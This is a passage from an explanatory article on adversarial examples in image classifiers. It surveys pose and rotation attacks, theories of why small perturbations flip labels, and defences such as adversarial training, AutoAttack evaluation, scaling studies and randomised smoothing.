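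They also added a class for fooling images and retrained the networks. This didn't help with MNIST, even after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had apparently learned to recognise this kind of computer-generated pattern, because it assigned 45 of 70 evolved pictures from an art website to the new class, even though people had bred them to be recognisable.

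### Rotating the picture

A change need not be small in any norm for people to ignore it. Turning a photograph slightly alters most of its pixel values, but the cup in it is still a cup. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 24 pixels in each direction. The attack has to choose only three numbers, so it can simply try many combinations and keep the most harmful. The target was a ResNet-50:

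| How the attacker chooses the rotation and shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 combinations on a grid | 31.4% |

Ten guesses at how to turn and shift a picture, made without knowing anything about the network except its outputs, reduced the network's accuracy much more than 200 gradient steps did. The loss has many low peaks across the possible turns and shifts, and the gradient method tends to get stuck on one. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite for changes to individual pixels.

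In the table, a single random rotation and shift lowers the network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The 31.4% accuracy comes from a stricter test, in which an image counts as a failure if any of the 775 combinations causes an error. Rotation can push part of the object out of the frame. To rule this out as the cause of the errors, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Accuracy under the grid attack was even lower, at 15.4%.

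Training a network to resist pixel changes did not protect it from the grid attack. On MNIST, a network trained against attacks within an L-infinity budget classified only 1.2% of the digits correctly under the grid attack, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network.

### Turning the object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, which can show views that rotating a flat picture cannot, such as the underside of a bus. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It labelled a median of only 3.09% of the pictures correctly when the objects were in random positions and orientations. The rendering itself was not the problem, because the network labelled 83% correctly when the objects stood upright at a usual distance.

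That figure understates how well the network would do on any realistic set of pictures, because the random positions included distant ones, where the object appears small. Most of the correct answers came from positions near the camera. A second experiment started only from poses that the network had recognised and changed one coordinate or angle at a time. Out of 100 random changes, the smallest that caused an error was typically a tilt of about 8 degrees or a sideways shift of 2 pixels.

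Alcorn and colleagues report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. This is weak evidence of shared errors, since AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of randomly chosen poses. Only 27.7% of ResNet-50's wrong labels matched those of Inception-v3.

An overturned bus keeps the arrangement of its parts, so a network that represents the bus by its parts and their relations might be expected to recognise it. A network that fails may not represent buses this way, or it may have seen too few examples, since ImageNet contains few overturned buses. To test whether more examples help, Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on unusual poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on these objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. The network had mostly learned how those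 particular objects look from odd angles, although 30 objects may be too few to learn anything more general.

These experiments did not include people, so the poses might have been hard for anyone. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested both people and models on 147 pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated. Each picture came with a choice of two labels, so guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time correctly labelled 98.9% of the rotated objects, while the best of five pure image networks scored 70.1%. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, which biases the test against networks in general. But on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, people were still almost perfect and the best image network scored 82%.

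Among the vision-language models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about level with people. By 2024, at least one general model had largely overcome the problem on this easy two-choice test, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. When Ollikka and colleagues showed people each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the image networks, but people and the networks made mistakes on different pictures.

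## Why small changes can flip a classification

The methods for computing adversarial images do not explain why such a small change can make a network misclassify almost any photograph. Researchers have looked for the cause in the arithmetic of networks, the training photographs, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Each explanation has some experimental support, but none accounts for all the results.

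### Many small shifts add up

Early speculation blamed extreme non-linearity in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. In a linear classifier, like the one with three pixels, the most harmful change shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m,

shift = ε × m × n

For a photograph with 150,528 values, an m of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. With only three values, it would be about 0.0001. The maximum change to each value is the same in both cases, but the shift grows with the number of values.

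Suppose the score for "bowl" rises by 5.9 relative to the score for "cup". Under the softmax function, this multiplies the odds of "bowl" over "cup" by e^5.9, or about 365. A classifier that favoured "cup" by 99 to 1 would then favour "bowl" by nearly 4 to 1.

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √n, or about 0.015. The attack's shift is 388 times as large because it changes every pixel in the direction that moves the output the same way.

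Designers build deep networks from components that behave linearly over wide ranges because these are easier to train, though the networks are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that this near-linear behavior makes the networks vulnerable. With a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, the attack raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%. The linear classifier for threes and sevens failed too, so the weakness is not limited to deep networks.

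However, the argument is incomplete, because the score of an unaltered picture is also a sum over all its pixels. A larger picture can therefore increase both the margin between the classes and the shift an attacker can cause, and the formula alone does not show which grows faster.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the space of possible images divides into regions within which the output is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to compute every boundary along a straight line between two images. If a network were linear around an image, the image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the line between the two crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction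 did.

Crossing regions mattered because the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that excess linearity causes the weakness.

These results refute the claim that a network is close to a single linear function between an image and its attacked version, but not the simpler point that the effects of many small pixel changes add up. The one-step attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can succeed even if the gradient's magnitudes are badly wrong, as long as enough of the pixel changes still help the attack.

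### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attributed the problem to patterns in the training photographs that predict the right label on ordinary images but no longer do so after a small attack. They called these patterns non-robust features. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. This goes beyond a preference for texture, which people can see.

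In their best-known experiment, a network learns from pictures that all look mislabelled:

1. Compute a small change that makes an ordinary network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat.
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
3. Treat the other training photographs in the same way, and train a new network on the results alone.
4. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

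The new network classifies many of the unaltered photographs correctly. If the experimenters choose the wrong classes at random, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the network can learn only from the small changes. Since what it learns helps it recognise real cats, the changes must contain patterns that also appear in photographs of cats. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that adds the patterns for "cat" can fool both.

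A weakness of the experiment is that the changes come from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. The new network may therefore be copying how the first one separates the classes, including any quirks in how it stores features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) interpret the result along these lines in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that the changes activate useful features in combinations that interfere with one another.

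### Features that share directions

A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features without overlap by giving each a direction perpendicular to all the others. If each feature is absent from most images, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which activating one feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

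Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An attacker who activates each feature by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the "cat" signal, though each contributes only 0.005. Ordinary pictures almost never contain all 100 features at once, so the network can learn to suppress the small amounts of interference that do occur, but an attacker can deliberately activate them together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why adversarial changes look like noise.

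*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for one dip when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and superposition.

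Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attack itself. Their small network compresses evidence for k classes into m numbers, with m smaller than k. Let v_i be the direction that stores evidence for class i, and let w_s and w_t be the directions from which the network reads the scores of the original class and the target class. The most effective attack changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

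v_i · (w_t − w_s)

The attack thus alters evidence for classes unrelated to either label if their directions overlap. Changes found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random changes. When m equalled k and every class had its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

In the small networks, whether an attack on one network also fooled another depended on how similarly the two arranged their features. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs for different classes occurred independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

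Image networks gave weaker support. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the classifier. For each attack, they compared the predicted and actual effects on the eight classes not involved. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but 0.16 when it had 10. The network with the 2-dimensional layer classified 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with the 10-dimensional layer. Overlap between classes therefore predicts attacks best in networks that classify poorly. However, the comparison leaves out features in earlier layers, which may also interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to create vulnerability.

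If superposition were the main cause, training against attacks should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activity into many features of which only a few are active at once. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

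F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

F is 4 when four features are equally active and close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly all the activity. F divided by the number of units in the layer is a measure of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice the original when networks had to distinguish only two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when they had to distinguish ten. Small networks tended to lose features, and large ones tended to gain them. A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features in the same number of units.

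Gorton and Lewis had found signs of the opposite in ResNet-18. Sparse autoencoders could more easily reconstruct the activity of robust versions trained on ImageNet, which suggests less superposition. The two results may be compatible, because Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks led to fewer features, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a harder task. Both groups measured superposition indirectly, and neither could change it in an ordinary image network to see whether robustness changed too. The amount of superposition may also matter less than how the features are arranged, since some of Gorton and Lewis's small robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict.

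In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Under adversarial training, the networks dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. Under ordinary training, they kept all 100 features at two of those levels. This suggests that adversarial training can reduce superposition by making a network abandon features that attacks easily destroy. However, the set-up made this result likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was several times larger than the largest value a weak feature could take.

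### What high dimension guarantees

Some theorists have argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples when its inputs have enough dimensions. Their proofs use concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a region fills less than half of a cube with thousands of dimensions, almost all of its points lie close to its boundary, so a small change is enough to move most of them out of the region.

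Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. An image with n values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, and the probability density of that class's images never exceeds U. Then the share of those images that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by a change of L2 length ε is at least

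1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the images are spread evenly through the cube, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to flip the classification of at least 99.3% of them. In an image with 150,528 values, that changes each value by about 0.0026 on average, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would apply to a person too.

Photographs, however, are not spread evenly through the cube. Almost every point in it is static, and photographs of cups occupy a tiny part. If a class fits into a volume V, its density must reach at least 1/V somewhere, so a tiny V makes U enormous and can make the guarantee worthless. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated these volumes by fitting a box around the images of each class. For photographs of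 vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 values, the average class had a volume of about e^(−80,000). The theorem's lower bound then falls far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The estimate is rough, because they had only 300 original photographs per class and added about 30,000 altered copies, including flipped, rotated and cropped ones.

Pal and colleagues have proved a counterpart to the inevitability theorem. A robust classifier can exist only if most images of at least one class lie in a volume that shrinks exponentially as n grows. Photographs appear to meet this condition. A guarantee that a robust classifier exists also requires the classes to be far enough apart, which nobody has been able to check for photographs. So geometry alone does not show whether photographs can be classified robustly.

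In practice, the number of values in an image still affects how easily a network is fooled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared the same pictures at four resolutions and trained separate networks on each. At 64 by 64 pixels, a typical change of about 4.0 steps per value was enough to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of the seed photographs. At 400 by 400, about 1.7 steps were enough. The trend reverses if the change is measured by its total L2 length, which rose from about 1.7 to 4.6 because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values.

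Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied two-class convolutional networks with random weights. They proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step is enough to change the network's answer for a given input. The theorem makes no assumption about how photographs are distributed. For an input x with n values, mostly not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√n. If the constant factor were 1, the step would be 1/388 of the length of an image with 150,528 values.

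The core of the proof is simple. With high probability, the network's output is at most a in size, and its gradient has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so it always keeps at least two thirds of that minimum length. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. The argument is a version of the linear explanation, because it relies on the gradient staying roughly constant over a short distance.

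The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows.
- The number of maps must not increase too much from one layer to the next.
- The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the widely used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU but have not proved it. "Most" in their title refers to networks with random weights, not trained ones. An untrained network has not learned to give correct answers, so the theorem shows only that its answers are unstable. Still, this instability exists before the network has learned any patterns from photographs, including fragile ones.

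### The images a network confidently assigns to a class

The inevitability theorems depend on how images of a class are distributed in the space of all possible inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies which inputs a network assigns to a class. It defines the network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as all inputs that the network labels "cat" with a probability above 0.9, whether or not they look like cats.

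Nobody can list every image in such a set, so the researchers sampled it. They started from an image of random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that made "cat" more probable, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stopped when the probability exceeded 0.9, then started again from new noise. The resulting images for an ordinary network still looked like noise to people.

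They measured the dimension of a set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the perpendicular directions in which the samples vary independently:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If all the variation is spread equally over two directions, d is 2. If one direction has nine times the variance of the other, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because the direction with less variance adds little. The other measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In a space with many dimensions, the two distances tend to be almost equal. For high-dimensional sets, this method gives only a lower bound on the dimension, since an accurate estimate would need far too many samples.

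The table gives the participation ratios.

| Network | Values per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

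On CIFAR-10, the neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary network's sets and about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the probability threshold with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the embeddings of an image and a caption. This is strict, since real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption. A caption of meaningless letters produced a set with about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

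Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment". They argue that this gap causes adversarial examples. If the set of images a network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction through the space of images, any photograph of a dog must lie close to that set.

They made the argument precise for a simple shape. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

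(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The first part comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With D = 3,072, it is about 509 for a 20-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In a simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose. Even 50 is far more than the squared length of about 3 that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. The ellipsoid therefore explains the direction of the effect, but not how close real adversarial examples are.

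### What 18 networks show about dimension

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from a typical input. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one with a robust accuracy of 0% to some of the most resistant available. Robust accuracy rose as dimension fell. The squared distance from random noise to a network's sets was near zero for the networks whose sets had the highest dimensions and about 600 for those whose sets had the lowest. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Among the ImageNet networks they tested, dimension also fell as robustness rose.

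Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had sets with about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had only 80 to 140 dimensions. Some samples from these sets looked like the animals, although each had started as noise. Most samples from higher-dimensional sets were unrecognisable.

The correlation does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Most of the robust networks became robust through some form of adversarial training, which could affect dimension and robustness independently. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce dimension. A stronger test would train networks to reduce dimension without using attacked images and measure whether robustness improved.

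The sampling method also makes the two measurements depend on each other. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, sampling stops almost where it started, and the samples have nearly the same participation ratio as the noise. The figure of 3,060 may then be largely a result of the short distance it is supposed to explain. Any such set has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

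The threshold of 0.9 also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks often assign a probability of at least 0.95 to test images they classify correctly, while robust networks typically assign 0.6 to 0.7. The threshold therefore includes typical images for ordinary networks but only unusually convincing ones for robust networks. This could make the robust networks' sets look smaller and more distant than they would at a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence.

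The comparison with people is also uneven, because its figures come from collections of photographs, whereas people would confidently recognise drawings of cats or photographs with static added. The set of images that people call "cat" must therefore be larger than the set of cat photographs, although it would still exclude the noise that the networks classify as cats.

One of the 18 networks is especially hard to fit into the theory. It had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, even though its sets had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. A network can become considerably more robust while its sets still have hundreds of times as many dimensions as natural images by this measure. Dimension may still limit how robust a network can be, but it is not the only factor.

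### Which explanations fit together

Several of the explanations conflict only in their strongest forms. Fragile patterns in photographs cannot be the sole cause of instability if networks with random weights are unstable too. Superposition cannot be necessary for every attack, and Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is. The researchers do disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the image, whereas in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the direction that represents it overlaps with those that decide the label.

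The weaker forms of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Photographs can contain fragile patterns, which a network can store in overlapping directions. An attack can then combine many small changes along those directions, and high-resolution images allow more of these changes. In such a network, the set of inputs confidently assigned to each class would pass close to most photographs, as Salvatore and colleagues observed. Their account of high-dimensional sets may therefore describe the vulnerability that the other mechanisms produce, rather than a separate cause of it.

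## Defences and how much robustness they have bought

Adversarial training makes small changes to the training images to make the network misclassify them, then adjusts the network's weights until it labels the changed images correctly. All the leading robust image classifiers build on this method. Most rival defences from its early years failed against properly designed attacks.

### Training on attacked images

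Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as one problem nested in another. If θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, and y for the correct label of image x, training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, and the outer part is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, one training step went like this:

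1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving each pixel value by 2 per step.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

The network meets each photograph many times, and each time the attack starts afresh against the current weights.

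The three-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 3) and bias −0.5 illustrates the last two steps. The attack changed its picture of a cup to (0.45, 0.65, 0.05), which scored −0.1, so the classifier labelled it "bowl" with a probability of 0.525. With a learning rate of 0.2, the update adds 0.2 × 0.525 = 0.105 times each pixel value to the matching weight, and 0.105 to the bias. The weights become about (2.047, −0.932, 3.005) and the bias −0.395. The attacked picture now scores 0.07, so it is labelled "cup" again. But most of the gain comes from the higher bias, which also raises the score of every picture of a bowl, making "cup" more likely. Attacked bowls in the same batch would lower the bias again.

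The attack in step 2 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single gradient sign steps at a large budget, the networks adapted to that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave every picture the same label when trained against the stronger attack.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each step of the attack needs its own pass through the network and back. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered ("clean") images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary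 training but 87.3% with adversarial training. A likely reason is that a robust network can't rely on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, even though these help predict the label in ordinary photographs.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Other researchers looked for defences that needed less computation, and several seemed to stop projected gradient descent almost completely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by denying the attacker a useful gradient. The harmful changes still existed, but gradient descent could no longer find them.

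Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But raising it from 0.54 to 0.56 still changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues get around such filters by running the real filter when classifying the picture, but treating it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is close enough because the filter's output resembles its input.

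Some defences instead transformed each picture at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Other defences cleaned the picture in a long loop of computations, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Attackers can avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

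With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%, while staying within the designers' stated budgets. The seventh kept 55%. The designers of three of the seven had proposed combining them with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47%.

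Simple checks can show signs of hidden gradients. An attack with many steps should never do worse than an attack with one, and access to the weights should never make an attacker less successful. An attack that can change the image without limit should bring accuracy to 0%, since it can replace the image with any other. If it doesn't, the attack is failing and the measured robust accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

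### A standard set of attacks

A network can also hide its gradient without anybody intending it. Suppose its scores are 4 for "cup", 2 for "bowl" and 1 for "vase". Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every answer the same, but the probability of "bowl" drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working with standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The usual loss then has no gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better. They proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale:

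−(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the picture of the cup, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67, both before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive only when the answer is wrong.

Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses the new loss. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks changes the answer.

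Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They offered the suite as a minimum test, since an attack designed for a particular defence may still do better. Croce and colleagues' public ranking, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack to test its entries. It excludes some kinds of defence that mainly obstruct gradients, and accepts outside evaluations with specially designed attacks. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* still described AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

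### The top of the leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes instead of ten.

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
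|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy on clean images networks lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs and more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, where published figures existed. The robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet (for the L-infinity budgets).

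On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by nearly 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, even though the newer figure comes from a stronger test. But no model on the leaderboard was more recent than 2024, and better methods may exist that nobody has submitted, so the top-ranked figures are not necessarily the best anyone has achieved.

### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million computer-generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss. For generated images of perfect quality, it reduces to

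loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E remains however much anyone spends. Converted to accuracy, it implies a ceiling of about 90%.

The formula also helped them divide a given amount of computing between a larger network and more images. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points higher than its predecessors. Training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching the human level would take around 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors that AI companies were using in 2024. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs behind the formula and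 assumes the same training methods, so it is better evidence that relying on scale alone is impractical than that the ceiling is exactly 90%.

To estimate human accuracy on the attacked images, three members of the team classified the 2,629 that their best network had misclassified. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

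Some of the attacked images, such as one labelled "horse", no longer looked like the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid because too few of the participants (people and GPT-4) recognised that object. These images break the condition that the true answer must stay the same within the budget. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

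The human figure is rough. Few people took part, and the attack targeted the network, so people might do worse against changes designed for them. The participants also misclassified some of the images before the attack, so it did not cause all their errors. A network with the same score would not necessarily see as people do, since even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied confidently accepted a far wider range of images than photographs cover.

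The top CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard is now only 1.57 points more robust than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and it has the same architecture. It uses a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that modifies a network after training. When an internal feature is close to its average value, the method replaces it with the average, so that small disturbances have no effect. This also flattens the gradient there, so tests that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, are especially important for these networks.

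### Guarantees instead of attacks

Attacks can only show that a network is vulnerable. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an image, up to a certain size, will alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that such a proof covers. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The best-known method for large images is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an exact guarantee. It turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote. The method makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The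 answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. With two classes, it is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture by a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability of "cup" from p_A to

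Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a change of length 1 lowers the share of votes for "cup" from 99% to 63%, so "cup" still wins. At length 1.16 the share falls to 50%, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. No other classifier with the same starting probabilities can do worse, so the proof doesn't require knowing the network's design.

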